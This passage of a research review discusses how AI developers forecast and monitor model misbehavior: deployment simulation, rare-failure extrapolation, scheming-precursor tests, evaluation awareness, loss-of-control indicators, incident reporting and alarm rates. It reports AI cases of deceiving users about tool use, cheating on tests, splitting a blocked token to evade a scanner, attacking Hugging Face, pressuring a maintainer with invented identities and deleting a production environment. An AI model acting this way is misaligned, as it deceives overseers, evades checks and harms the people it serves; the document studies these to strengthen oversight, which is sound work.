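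Deployment simulation turns this into a forecast that the company can check. Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, describe five steps:

1. Pick user messages at random from recent conversations with the current model. Keep everything up to that message and delete the rest.
2. Have the unreleased model write the next reply.
3. Search the replies for kinds of misbehavior that are not yet on the list.
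4. Count each kind of misbehavior with a fixed language-model grader. The rate is the forecast.
5. After release, run the same graders on real conversations with the new model and compare.

The study used about 1.3 million ChatGPT conversations from four releases between August 2025 and March 2026. It tracked 20 kinds of misbehavior, including forbidden content such as sexual material and actions such as deceiving the user about tool use. The main results exclude business accounts, conversations with attached files and OpenAI's coding agent Codex, so they mostly concern a chatbot.

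### How close the forecasts came

It is easiest to predict whether a rate will rise or fall. Among the kinds of forbidden content whose rate changed by a factor of at least 1.5, the simulation predicted the direction correctly in 12 of 13 cases. OpenAI's usual test, a set of prompts that had caused problems before, was right in seven of the 13.

The check on GPT-5.4 was the strictest because the researchers froze their forecasts before looking at the rates after release, although the forecasts included a software update made after the model came out. The table shows how often the simulation came closer to the actual rate than two simpler methods. One estimated the rate from the troublesome prompts, and the other assumed each rate would match the previous model's.

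| Kinds of misbehavior | Simulation closer than troublesome prompts | Simulation closer than assuming no change |
|---|---|---|
| Rate changed by at least 1.5 times | 4 of 4 | 8 of 11 |
| Rate changed by less | 2 of 5 | 3 of 9 |
| All | 6 of 9 | 11 of 20 |

The researchers preregistered the hypothesis that the simulation would beat the assumption of no change, but it did not (p = 0.66). The simulation did narrowly beat the troublesome prompts (p = 0.047).

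Williams and colleagues point to the first row, where the simulation did well. But nobody knows before release which rates will change, so a company would rather know how often a large change follows when the simulation forecasts one.

Across 60 combinations of release and misbehavior, the forecast and actual rates had a correlation of 0.91 on a logarithmic scale. Some kinds of misbehavior are about a hundred times as common as others, so any method that distinguishes the common kinds from the rare ones will get a high correlation. Most forecasts were within a factor of two to five of the actual rate, which is more informative than the correlation.

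The worst forecast was for "calculator hacking", where the model uses its web browser to do arithmetic while acting as if it had searched for something. The simulation predicted 1.7 cases per 100,000 replies, but the actual rate was 35.2, about 21 times as high. The method's best success also involved calculator hacking, which first appeared in an earlier model, GPT-5.1. When the researchers later ran the simulation for that release, their search found the behavior, so the method would have revealed this new kind of misbehavior before release.

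To find out why the forecasts were off, the researchers had GPT-5.4 answer its own real conversations again. Because the users' requests were the same, any difference from the actual rates had to come from the simulated environment. The environment caused most of the largest errors. Without its effect, the worst remaining forecast would have been off by a factor of about 2.5. OpenAI has since fixed one suspected cause, a difference in how the test generated replies.

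Agents are harder to simulate because their tools depend on the outside world, and a test shouldn't let an unreleased model delete real files. Williams and colleagues had another language model make up what each tool would have returned. They tried this on about 120,000 runs by OpenAI employees' coding agents. A judge, also a language model, saw one real and one simulated continuation and tried to pick the real one. At first, it chose the simulated one 11.6% of the time. It did so 49.5% of the time, close to the 50% expected from guessing, once the simulator could see the original run, the project's code at the time and past tool replies, and could read network services.

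When GPT-5.4 repeated its own work in these simulated runs, the rates of misbehavior were similar to those in the real runs. This is impressive, but GPT-5.4 was both the judge and the simulator, so the two may have the same blind spots. A forecast for the next model, checked after release, would be stronger evidence.

Outside groups could use a less accurate version of this method, based on public conversations, to roughly check a company's claims, at least for chatbots. With public conversations from 2023 and 2024, predictions were off by a factor of 2.44 on average, compared with 1.75 for recent private ones. Predictions from the public data about which of two models would do better were correct 64% of the time.

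### Forecasting from the most failure-prone queries

A failure that happens once in ten million conversations has only about a 10% chance of appearing in a simulation of one million, but a large deployment would produce such failures regularly.

Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), most of them at Anthropic, offer a way around this in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*. They estimate each query's elicitation probability, the chance that it would produce the bad reply, instead of waiting for that reply to appear. A developer can calculate this for a specific bad reply without seeing the model write it, by multiplying the probabilities the model assigns to each successive token in the reply.

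Jones and colleagues found that the highest elicitation probability in a sample of queries grows predictably with the sample's size. A developer might, for example, test 10,000 queries and want to know what will happen with 10 million.

| Elicitation probability of at least | Queries in the test | Forecast for 10 million queries |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000,000 | 100 | 100,000 |
| 1 in 100,000 | 10 | 10,000 |
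| 1 in 10,000 | 1 | 1,000 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 0 | 100 |
| 1 in 100 | 0 | 10 |
| 1 in 10 | 0 | 1 |

In the test, each tenfold rise in probability leaves a tenth as many queries. If this continues, the deployment will include one query that produces the bad reply about one time in ten. It will also produce one or two bad replies in total, if users send each query once. Had the developer simply sent each of the 10,000 test queries once, there would have been only about a 0.1% chance of seeing the behavior at all. (The straight-line pattern has to bend eventually, since a probability cannot exceed one, and a real forecast has to allow for that.)

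Jones and colleagues report that their forecasts worked for up to a thousand times as many queries as in the test, the same increase as in the example. The behaviors they forecast included helping with dangerous chemical synthesis and taking power-seeking actions.

This method extrapolates further than any other forecast in this field, but to a larger number of queries rather than further into the future. It assumes that users' queries resemble the test queries, so if people start giving the model a new kind of task, the worst query may come from a group that the test never sampled. The developer also has to specify the behavior in advance, so the method would not have discovered calculator hacking.

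A developer can know that a rare failure will happen without knowing what it will look like. *PosteriorBench* (2026) compares methods for generating realistic examples of a chosen behavior, such as profanity or switching languages. None of the earlier training methods beat a simple baseline, which samples replies until enough show the behavior and then trains a copy of the model on those that do. For a one-in-a-million behavior, the baseline needs to sample about a million replies to get each example.

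### Apollo's tests for precursors of scheming

For the most dangerous behaviors, some developers instead test for a simpler ability that a model would need first, and plan to act when a model shows it. Apollo Research's *Our scheming precursor evals had limited predictive power* (2025) checked whether Apollo's own tests of this type had worked.

Scheming means covertly pursuing goals of one's own. In May 2024, Apollo built tests of two abilities that it considered necessary for scheming:

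- **Reasoning about itself.** In one task, the model has to write an email containing a certain word, but a filter scrambles the word. The model has to notice this and take the word off the filter's list.
- **Reasoning about what others know.** In another, it has to order supplies for a party that will reveal a baby's sex, using a doctor's email, without letting the user find out. That includes deleting two emails.

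In December 2024, Apollo published tests of scheming itself, in which the model discovers that its assigned goal conflicts with what its developers or users want. Every task in both sets had easy, medium and hard versions, with fewer hints in the harder ones. Apollo later ran 22 models 100 times on each task.

The precursor scores explained little of the variation in scheming scores. The easy versions of the precursor tests were somewhat useful, while the hard ones were neutral or misleading. Apollo also tried a grid of 100 threshold pairs at each difficulty, looking for a rule such as "no model below 0.3 on the precursors scores above 0.1 on scheming". Some rules had few misses, but often because they were almost trivial, with a scheming threshold as high as 0.85.

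This is partly because the precursor tests mostly tracked how capable a model was, while the scheming tests mostly tracked something else. Precursor scores had a correlation of 0.816 with general capability, which accounts for about 67% of the variation in those scores. For scheming scores, the correlation was only 0.412, which accounts for about 17%. Apollo thinks the scheming tests partly measured willingness, which a test of ability would miss.

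The hard versions could not show which model was getting close to scheming, because nearly every model failed them. The hard filter task, for example, depends on the model having one unusual insight, that something is changing its output, and even very capable models often scored zero.

Apollo calls this a small piece of evidence, and other precursor tests may work better. The result also concerns only whether one test predicts another, so even a perfect correlation would not have shown whether either test predicts scheming in real use. Apollo recommends testing for the dangerous ability directly where possible. That seems right, although it gives up some of the lead time that made precursors attractive.

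### When a model recognizes the test

Evaluation awareness is a model's recognition that it is being tested. If the model then behaves differently, the test result may not predict its behavior in real use. OpenAI says this awareness "has already influenced the results" of tests that judge alignment by behavior.

Williams and colleagues measured how often GPT-5.2 could recognize a test, or reasoned about being in one:

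| Measure | Real use | Deployment simulation | Traditional alignment tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Classified as a test when another copy of the model was asked | 5.4% | 5.1% | almost 100% |
| Reasoning states that this is an evaluation | 0.018% | 0.007% | 1.2% to 26.8% |
| Reasoning is about the oversight process | 0.12% | 0.08% | 62% to 76% |

Replaying real conversations removes most of the clues that a model is being tested. The table doesn't show how much those clues affect behavior, because a model can recognize a test without changing its behavior.

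*Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness* (Hsu and Arnesen, 2026) compared how six models behaved in safety tests and in similar real situations at OpenAI. In these situations, an agent on a long task runs into a warning, a restriction or an obstacle. All six models behaved worse in the tests, whereas the usual worry is that models will behave better when they think someone is checking.

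The gap was largest for the models that most often stated a wrong guess about what the test was measuring. Telling a model it was being tested made no significant difference, but telling it the test's correct purpose or a false one shifted its results substantially, in opposite directions. One possible explanation is that an agent that thinks the test measures persistence will push past a warning it would heed in real work.

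Claude Fable 5.2 shows the more familiar pattern. In *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, peralice (2026) gave models a task designed to tempt them to cheat. Some runs began with an added line: "This environment is part of a benchmark that measures agent behaviour."

| Model | Cheated without the line | Cheated with the line |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 57% | 53% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 34% | 7% |

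The line also hints at the purpose of the test, so this result fits Hsu and Arnesen's finding quite well. Fable 5.2 cheated less than a seventh as often as its predecessor with the line, but about three-fifths as often without it. A company that tested models only in settings they recognized would therefore greatly overestimate the improvement. The post is tentative, though, and the comparison covers a single task.

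Companies could correct for evaluation awareness if its effect were constant and known. Anthropic's investigators found that evaluation awareness shaped a concrete choice in 43% of audit transcripts for Claude Mythos 5.2, compared with 32% to 36% for three earlier models. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) objects that the company gave little or no estimate of how much, or in which direction, this changed the model's behavior. The objection is strong because the OpenAI and Fable results point in opposite directions.

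OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* (2026), published on 3 December, treats evaluation awareness as a limit on how well the results of fixed tests hold outside the test. OpenAI uses these tests for known risks, alongside monitoring, deployment simulation and adversarial audits. It has also begun to track the gap between tests and real use directly. According to Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*, staff from Transluce, an outside lab, will spend six weeks at OpenAI examining how well the company's internal tests capture deception, manipulation and cheating.

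### Misalignment that starts after release

Even a perfectly realistic test would miss a problem that did not exist yet. Redwood Research's *Risk reports need to address deployment-time spread of misalignment* argues that this is the most plausible way for AI systems to become consistently hostile in the near future. The argument goes like this:

1. A model has mostly good motives and passes its tests honestly.
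2. In real use, it gets tasks with more ambition and more resources than any test offered. In rare cases, one copy adopts a harmful long-term goal.
3. A copy with such a goal has a reason to recruit others, because more copies working on the goal make success more likely.
4. It influences them through shared code, memory files, the internet or, in an extreme case, by tampering with the servers that run the model.

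The copies do not have to deceive anyone during testing, so this could happen with models less capable than a model would need to be to hide its goals from the start.

Suppose a harmful goal arises on its own in one of every million runs, so that ten million runs produce ten cases. If each case passes the goal to 0.5 others on average, the total is 10 ÷ (1 − 0.5) = 20. If each passes it to 0.9 others, the total is 100, and if the average is above one, the total keeps growing until something stops the spread. A test that runs each copy separately could correctly measure how often the goal arises on its own and still be wrong about the total. But a developer could test for spread before release by planting a bad example in a shared project and watching whether other copies pick it up. Redwood also recommends tests aimed at spread, so its argument is mainly against testing copies in isolation.

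Redwood's observed case is Grok, xAI's chatbot, which for a time often called itself "MechaHitler" on X. Redwood thinks the trait spread because the chatbot came across its own earlier posts online. The case supports the idea that an odd trait can become common during deployment. It is weak evidence for the rest of Redwood's argument, because a chatbot repeating an offensive name has no long-term plan and everyone could see what it was doing. Showing that the posts caused the spread would also require ruling out a change in the instructions that every copy received.

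The attack on Hugging Face came from an internal test, but it is a closer match in one respect, because agents joined it after sharing messages. But training had already made their model more prone to such behavior, so the messages were not the only cause.

Redwood considers the full scenario quite unlikely with current models because they are too unreliable and too poor at stealth and long-term planning. Anthropic gave a similar reason in its risk report on Claude Mythos, the only company report Redwood found that discussed the problem for a particular model. Redwood expects this reason to stop holding as models improve. It also doubts that a lack of incidents in earlier deployments can provide the same reassurance, because each new model can do things the previous one could not.

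### How far ahead the forecasts reach

The best-supported forecasts predict fairly common chatbot misbehavior one release ahead. OpenAI set its threshold for detecting new kinds of misbehavior in GPT-5.4 at about 0.003% of traffic, or one case in 33,000. For a named behavior, extrapolating from the worst queries can predict much rarer failures, as long as people keep using the model in similar ways.

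Even a good forecast may become inaccurate before the next release. Williams and colleagues found that rates often varied more during a single deployment than between one model and the next. Some of that variation coincided with updates to the model's instructions, so a company should probably repeat the simulation after each major update, using the most recent conversations.

Tests before release have their weakest record on long agent runs. OpenAI's existing tests missed the failures of its long-running model. In one, a scanner blocked the agent for using a password-like token, and the agent then split the token into two pieces, disguised them and put them back together when the program ran. A test that judged one action at a time could have passed every step.

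Testing at release can also be too late. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) notes that the Hugging Face incident happened long before any final version existed, so testing only that version could not have caught it. Apollo wants outside evaluators to have the same access as employees during development.

OpenAI turned the long-running model's failures into new tests, and reports that improving on these tests led to safer behavior in real use. This is one of the few cases where a company links agents' test results to their later behavior, although OpenAI gives no figures. Such tests can show that a known failure is coming back, but someone has to see the failure in use first.

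## Indicator sets proposed for AI agents

In the first half of 2026, three groups published proposals for what governments and companies should track. Their lists come from documented cases, interviews and reasoning about how AI systems could do harm. None of the three tested whether more harm follows when an indicator rises.

### Seven indicators of loss of control

*AI Loss of Control Risk* (Tkeshelashvili, Verma and Kelly, 2026) uses a method that US intelligence analysts developed during the Cold War. Analysts list the things an enemy would probably do before an attack (the indicators), then look for evidence that they are happening (the indications). The paper applies this method to loss of control, in which an AI system has gone so far beyond its authorized limits that its operator can't prevent, contain or reverse the results.

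| Indicator | Meaning | Possible evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Scheming | Covertly pursuing other goals while appearing to cooperate | Missing reasoning steps, invented explanations |
| Manipulation | Exploiting vulnerable people or weak oversight | Messages that pressure a reviewer |
| Deception | Systematically creating false beliefs | Different answers in tests and in real use |
| Self-preservation | Avoiding shutdown, correction or replacement | A disabled shutdown script |
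| Unauthorized resource acquisition | Obtaining access, permissions or help beyond set limits | Unexpected network connections, unusual permission requests |
| Goal misgeneralization | Competently pursuing a goal that only resembled the intended one in training | Goals met by harmful means |
| Model and behavior drift | Gradually losing good behavior during deployment | Unlogged changes to the model |

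Tkeshelashvili and her co-authors work at the Institute for Security and Technology, a US think tank. They drew on four closed meetings with AI companies and researchers, follow-up interviews and two crisis simulations. They also cite documented cases, which show that such behaviors occur but can't show that they come before a loss of control, because none had been confirmed.

Unauthorized resource acquisition is the easiest of the seven to count, because software can check an agent's connections and permissions against a list of allowed ones. Scheming and goal misgeneralization are explanations of behavior, so two reviewers could agree on what an agent did and still disagree about the label. The categories are also very broad. Tkeshelashvili and colleagues treat insecure code as goal misgeneralization and cite an analysis that found vulnerabilities in about 12% of AI-generated code, so an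 indicator that included insecure code would be triggered constantly.

The proposal also has warning levels from 0 to 5, defined with words such as "sporadic" and "widespread" instead of rates. The Institute for Security and Technology's *What We Knew Would Happen Is Happening* (2026) applies them to three sets of incidents from the summer and puts all three at Level 2. But under the original definitions, two indicators in the same system are enough for Level 3, and three in a single case are among the signs of Level 4. The report identifies two indicators in the attack on Hugging Face and three in a test by the UK AI Security Institute, where an agent tried to slip malicious code into an open-source project and invented online identities to pressure the maintainer, who refused. If the scale's creators can assign a lower level than its wording suggests, other users will probably disagree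 about which level applies too.

The August analysis also identifies three conditions that all the incidents shared: some safety classifiers were off, nobody was monitoring in real time, and there was a route to the internet. These may be more useful than the seven indicators because a developer can check them before a run starts. We would still need to know how many tests ran under the same conditions without an incident.

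### Traces visible from outside

Bollinger, Aboserie and colleagues (2026), in *Signals in the Noise*, looked for signs that people outside the AI companies could detect. They interviewed 14 practitioners from fields such as cybersecurity, investigations and AI safety, and considered two scenarios, one in which an agent escapes and gathers resources and another in which an agent with legitimate access gradually goes beyond its role. Their example of the second is an Amazon coding agent that received a routine bug to fix in December 2025 and decided to delete and rebuild the production environment, causing a 13-hour outage.

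They list 12 traces and rate each for feasibility and value. This is a selection:

| Trace | Feasibility | Value |
|---|---|---|
| Transcripts that users post of AI systems disobeying or manipulating them | High | High |
| Work far more thorough or sophisticated than the task needs | High | High |
| Network traffic to the companies that run AI models | Medium | High |
| Unexpected connections, or copies on other infrastructure | Low, but high with regulatory access | High |
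| Procurement and budget records that show an institution drifting | High | Medium |
| Activity at a nonhuman pace | Medium | Low |

All of these ratings are judgments, and the preference for output over timing comes from just three interviewees. They thought an agent could easily imitate office hours but would often do far more than a human attacker would bother to. One imagined that a person would disguise a single function, while an AI would disguise the entire codebase.

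Excessive thoroughness is a plausible sign of an attack, but ordinary coding agents also do more than they are asked. In the coding sessions Tang and colleagues studied, about a tenth of the misalignments involved an agent going beyond the request, usually with little harm. An alarm for excessive thoroughness could therefore produce frequent false positives.

One security engineer's comment is better supported than the ratings because it draws on years of attempts to flag unusual server and browser behavior automatically. He said, "we never really succeeded at that". Signatures that people wrote for known threats had worked better. Bollinger and colleagues acknowledge this but still consider anomaly detection the most practical approach, because nobody can write a signature for a threat they haven't seen.

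The attack on Hugging Face came less than three weeks after the study appeared on 23 June, and it offers an informal check on the study's indicators. The agents exploited a previously unknown software flaw and broke into another company to do well on a benchmark, a clear mismatch between effort and goal. They also made unexpected outside connections. Monitoring traffic to model providers would probably have revealed nothing, because OpenAI was running the agents itself. The partial match is encouraging, but this is one case examined afterward.

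The study also cites measurements by the Centre for Long-Term Resilience, a British think tank, which analyzed more than 183,000 publicly shared transcripts and identified 698 credible incidents related to scheming between October 2025 and March 2026. The monthly number of incidents rose 4.9-fold, though some of that rise could come from more people using agents or posting their transcripts. People also tend to post a conversation because something odd happened in it, so the ratio of one incident per 262 transcripts doesn't measure how often incidents occur in ordinary use.

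### A deliberately low threshold

Companies usually run new models internally before they release them, and outsiders see little of this. *Risk Reporting for Developers' Internal AI Model Use* (Delaney, Maheshwari and colleagues, 2026) proposes a standard report on a model's means, motive and opportunity to cause harm. Under motive, developers would report any concerning autonomous behavior, with a "deliberately low" threshold. An attempted unauthorized action, even if it did no damage, or an anomaly that merely deserves investigation would qualify.

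A low threshold for logging helps a company learn from incidents it might otherwise not record. At Texas City, three of the eight serious blowdown drum incidents never got into a company database. But the low threshold makes the total number of entries unreliable as a measure, because it depends on what employees find odd and how much time they have to write it down. A company could keep the low threshold for its log and calculate trends only from entries that meet a fixed definition.

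Delaney and colleagues also want developers to report what share of known bad behavior their AI monitors catch and how often the monitors raise false alarms. To test the whole system, developers would train some models to be deliberately misaligned and see whether the safeguards detect them. These are the strongest parts of the proposal because the measurements could show that the safeguards work poorly. However, models deliberately trained to be misaligned may behave differently from a model that becomes misaligned on its own.

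The proposed timing suits AI better than an annual report would. A developer would update its safety argument within 14 days if a model's means, motive or opportunity had increased, and report every three months otherwise. The report is quarterly partly because many small changes can together make a system riskier. The recommendations extend what companies such as Anthropic already publish, so they are based on current practice and safety reasoning, not on evidence that the listed items predict sabotage.

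### Which reporting laws cover near misses

*Effective Mitigations for Systemic Risks from General-Purpose AI* (2024) reports a survey in which between 70% and 91% of experts, depending on the type of risk, agreed that disclosing incidents, near misses and security threats would effectively reduce that risk. These figures reflect experts' forecasts, not measurements of the effect of disclosure.

The laws only partly address this. The table follows a summary by METR (2026), except for the details on near misses in Europe.

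| Rules | Status in December 2026 | Near misses |
|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53 | In force since January 2026 | Covers a model that deceptively subverts its developer's controls (15 days to report) and incidents that pose an imminent risk of death or serious injury (24 hours) |
| EU AI Act and its Code of Practice | Companies have had to comply since August 2025, with enforcement from August 2026 | Covered indirectly |
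| New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315 | Start on 1 January 2027 | Similar to California, but with 72 hours instead of 15 days |

California's rule on deceptive subversion is the closest to a near-miss requirement because it applies even when no one is hurt. But it would not cover an agent that openly tried to delete a database and was stopped by a permission check.

In Europe, companies that sign the *Code of Practice for GPAI* (2025) must update their risk report on a model if they have reasonable grounds, such as near misses, to believe that something has materially undermined their case for its safety. When they report a serious incident, they must also include patterns from their monitoring that seem connected to it, such as totals of near misses. They can leave this information out of the first report and provide it in a later update or in the final report, which is due within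 60 days after the company resolves the incident. Near-miss data submitted this way can help explain the incident, but the regulator may receive it too late for it to serve as a warning.

None of these provisions requires a regular count of near misses with a denominator. California requires large developers to send the state summaries of their internal-use risks, normally every three months, and those summaries would be a natural place for such a count. *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (2025) examines nine safety-critical industries and discusses mandatory reporting thresholds and voluntary channels. For AI agents, it would make sense to require reports of a few precisely defined events and provide a voluntary channel for unusual ones.

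### An illustrative set of tiers

The table below adapts the four tiers of API RP 754 to a company that uses a coding agent. It is an illustration, not a tested standard. It measures oversight by counting gaps (unmonitored runs, audits not done, and planted tests not caught), so an increase in any row is a bad sign.

| Tier | Unit | Denominator | Owner | Action if it rises |
|---|---|---|---|---|
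| 1. Serious unrequested harm | Events nobody can fully reverse, such as the loss of customer data with no backup | Per million sessions | Head of engineering | After even one event, suspend the agent's access to that type of system and investigate |
| 2. Lesser unrequested harm | Events someone had to repair, such as a short outage or a false report that a colleague relied on | Per 10,000 sessions | Manager of the agent product | Compare model versions and types of task, then change the instructions or permissions |
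| 3. Blocked dangerous actions | Blocks that a reviewer confirms would otherwise have caused Tier 1 or 2 harm | Per 10,000 sessions | Security team | Check whether the blocking software changed; if not, narrow the agent's permissions |
| 4a. Unmonitored runs | Runs that no monitor covered | All runs in the billing records | Infrastructure team | Stop unmonitored runs that have access to production systems |
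| 4b. Missed audits | Random audits not finished on time | All audits due | Internal audit | Give the agent no new permissions until the audits are done |
| 4c. Missed tests | Planted dangerous actions that got through | All planted actions | Risk officer outside the product team | Distrust any fall in Tiers 1 to 3, and repair the check that failed |

The denominator for unmonitored runs comes from billing records because a monitor can't count runs it never received. The risk officer sits outside the product team so that the person who monitors risk doesn't also run the business activities that create it. The *Code of Practice for GPAI* requires the same separation for executives.

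Tier 3 should also include dangerous actions that only luck stopped, such as the command at OpenAI that timed out.

The company should look at Tier 4 first, because a fall in blocks may only mean that the software catches less. If blocks drop from 600 to 450 a month while the catch rate on planted actions drops from 80% to 50%, estimated attempts have risen from 750 to 900 a month.

A Tier 1 count of zero also doesn't show that the true rate is zero. If a company has no serious events in *n* independent sessions, the true rate could still be as high as about 3 ÷ *n* (the upper end of a 95% confidence range). After a million sessions with none, serious events could still occur about once in 333,000 sessions.

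Nobody knows whether the lower tiers in this table would predict the higher ones. A company could begin with Tiers 2 and 3, which should have enough events to test this, and check whether teams with more blocked actions in one month have more incidents of lesser harm in the next. It would need to compare teams that do similar work.

### How many alarms would be true

Both the harm counts and the blocks depend on alarms that somebody has to review. Suppose a monitor catches 90% of bad sessions and raises a false alarm on 2.4% of harmless ones. The 90% is an assumption, and the 2.4% is AgentForesight's result on benchmark runs. The two base rates are Transluce's figures for severe monitor evasion in public sessions (1.9%) and severe overselling in its own (0.1%). For 100,000 sessions:

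| | 1.9% of sessions are bad | 0.1% of sessions are bad |
|---|---|---|
| Bad sessions | 1,900 | 100 |
| True alarms | 1,710 | 90 |
| False alarms | 2,354 | 2,398 |
| Share of alarms that are true | 42% | 3.6% |
| Review time per true alarm, at 10 minutes per alarm | 24 minutes | 4.6 hours |

The monitor is equally good in both columns. In the second, reviewers would dismiss about 27 false alarms for every real one, and they could easily start dismissing all alarms. For half of the alarms to be real at the lower base rate, the company would have to cut false alarms to 0.09% of harmless sessions.

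Having a second monitor review every alarm can raise the share that are true. If it were as accurate as the first and its errors were independent, 81 true alarms and about 58 false ones would remain, so 58% would be true. The two monitors together would miss nine more cases than the first alone. Real monitors are unlikely to be fully independent, though.

The right threshold also depends on what an alarm does. A company can accept many false alarms if each one only pauses an agent for a minute while another automatic check runs. An alarm that wakes an engineer or stops a release requires a much more reliable signal.

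### Where the comparison with plants breaks down

**New models make annual counts harder to compare.** Plants keep most of their equipment from year to year, but an AI company's annual count may cover three models, and the newest may be able to do things the others could not. OpenAI's earlier models gave up when they ran into the restriction that its long-running model also encountered. A record of harmless failed attempts would have been reassuring until a model succeeded. Companies can reduce the problem by running old and new models side by side on the same kind of work and reporting each version separately.

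Copies of a model share the same weights and often the same instructions, so one flaw can affect all of them at once, whereas a corroded pipe in Texas doesn't make a pipe in Ohio leak on the same day. Bollinger and colleagues note that a software vendor may run one agent for hundreds of client organizations, none of which can see the pattern across the others. A client might dismiss a single strange action, but the vendor could notice two hundred of them, which is a good reason to make vendors responsible for some of the counting. Because copies can fail together, a low average failure rate can also hide the risk of thousands of failures in an afternoon.

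**Agents may respond to measurement.** Unlike a pipe, an agent may recognize a planted test, and training may teach it to avoid whatever its monitor detects. Delaney and colleagues advise companies redacting public reports to consider that a misbehaving AI system could read them. A company should therefore keep some of its tests out of training data.

It is much easier to find out whether a warning sign contributes to harm or merely accompanies it with agents than with plants, because a developer can often replay an agent's session a thousand times with one condition changed. Nobody can rerun the morning of the Texas City explosion with a working level transmitter to see whether the outcome would change.

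### What high volume can and cannot do

The best reason to expect more from indicators for agents is the amount of data. To detect a halving of events that happen once a decade at a refinery, researchers need about 470 site-years in each group. A busy AI company can record millions of sessions in a month. By the same formula, detecting a doubling takes about 24 ÷ *r* sessions in each group, where *r* is the lower rate:

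| Lower rate of the harm | Sessions needed in each group |
|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 2,400 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 240,000 |
| 1 in 10 million | 240 million |

A company could test an indicator of common misbehavior within days, which no refinery could do. If the harm occurs once in ten million sessions, a company with a million sessions a day would need about eight months of data in each group, and it would probably replace the model before collecting that much.

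Sessions are also not independent, so these numbers are too low. The 18-point gap that Tang and colleagues found between sessions that follow misaligned and clean ones implies a correlation of about 0.18 between neighboring sessions in a project. If the same correlation holds for every pair of sessions in a project, and each project has *m* sessions:

effective number of sessions = total sessions ÷ (1 + 0.18 × (*m* − 1))

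With 20 sessions per project, 10,000 sessions provide about as much information as 2,300 independent ones. The correlation between sessions may be lower for rare harms, but a flaw shared by all copies of an agent could make it much higher, because failures with the same cause are in some ways one event.

According to the Institute for Security and Technology, Anthropic searched 141,006 runs from its cybersecurity evaluations and found six in which Claude had reached the open internet and gained access to real organizations' systems. Finding these runs would be very difficult without complete logs, but they belonged to only three incidents, far too few to test a warning sign.

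The rate of six in 141,006 runs, or about one in 23,500, is also misleading. The six incidents were possible only because someone had left internet access on by mistake, and the rate among runs with that mistake may have been far higher. For rare severe harm, companies may therefore learn more by counting how often such dangerous conditions occur than by waiting for enough disasters to calculate a rate.

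Pooling data from several companies would help if they recorded the same things. The Institute for Security and Technology found that the summer's disclosures differed widely in detail, and asked what a standard form should contain. The form should at least include the number of runs searched, the number that had the same access, and the search method. Without these, nobody can combine one company's six runs with another's.
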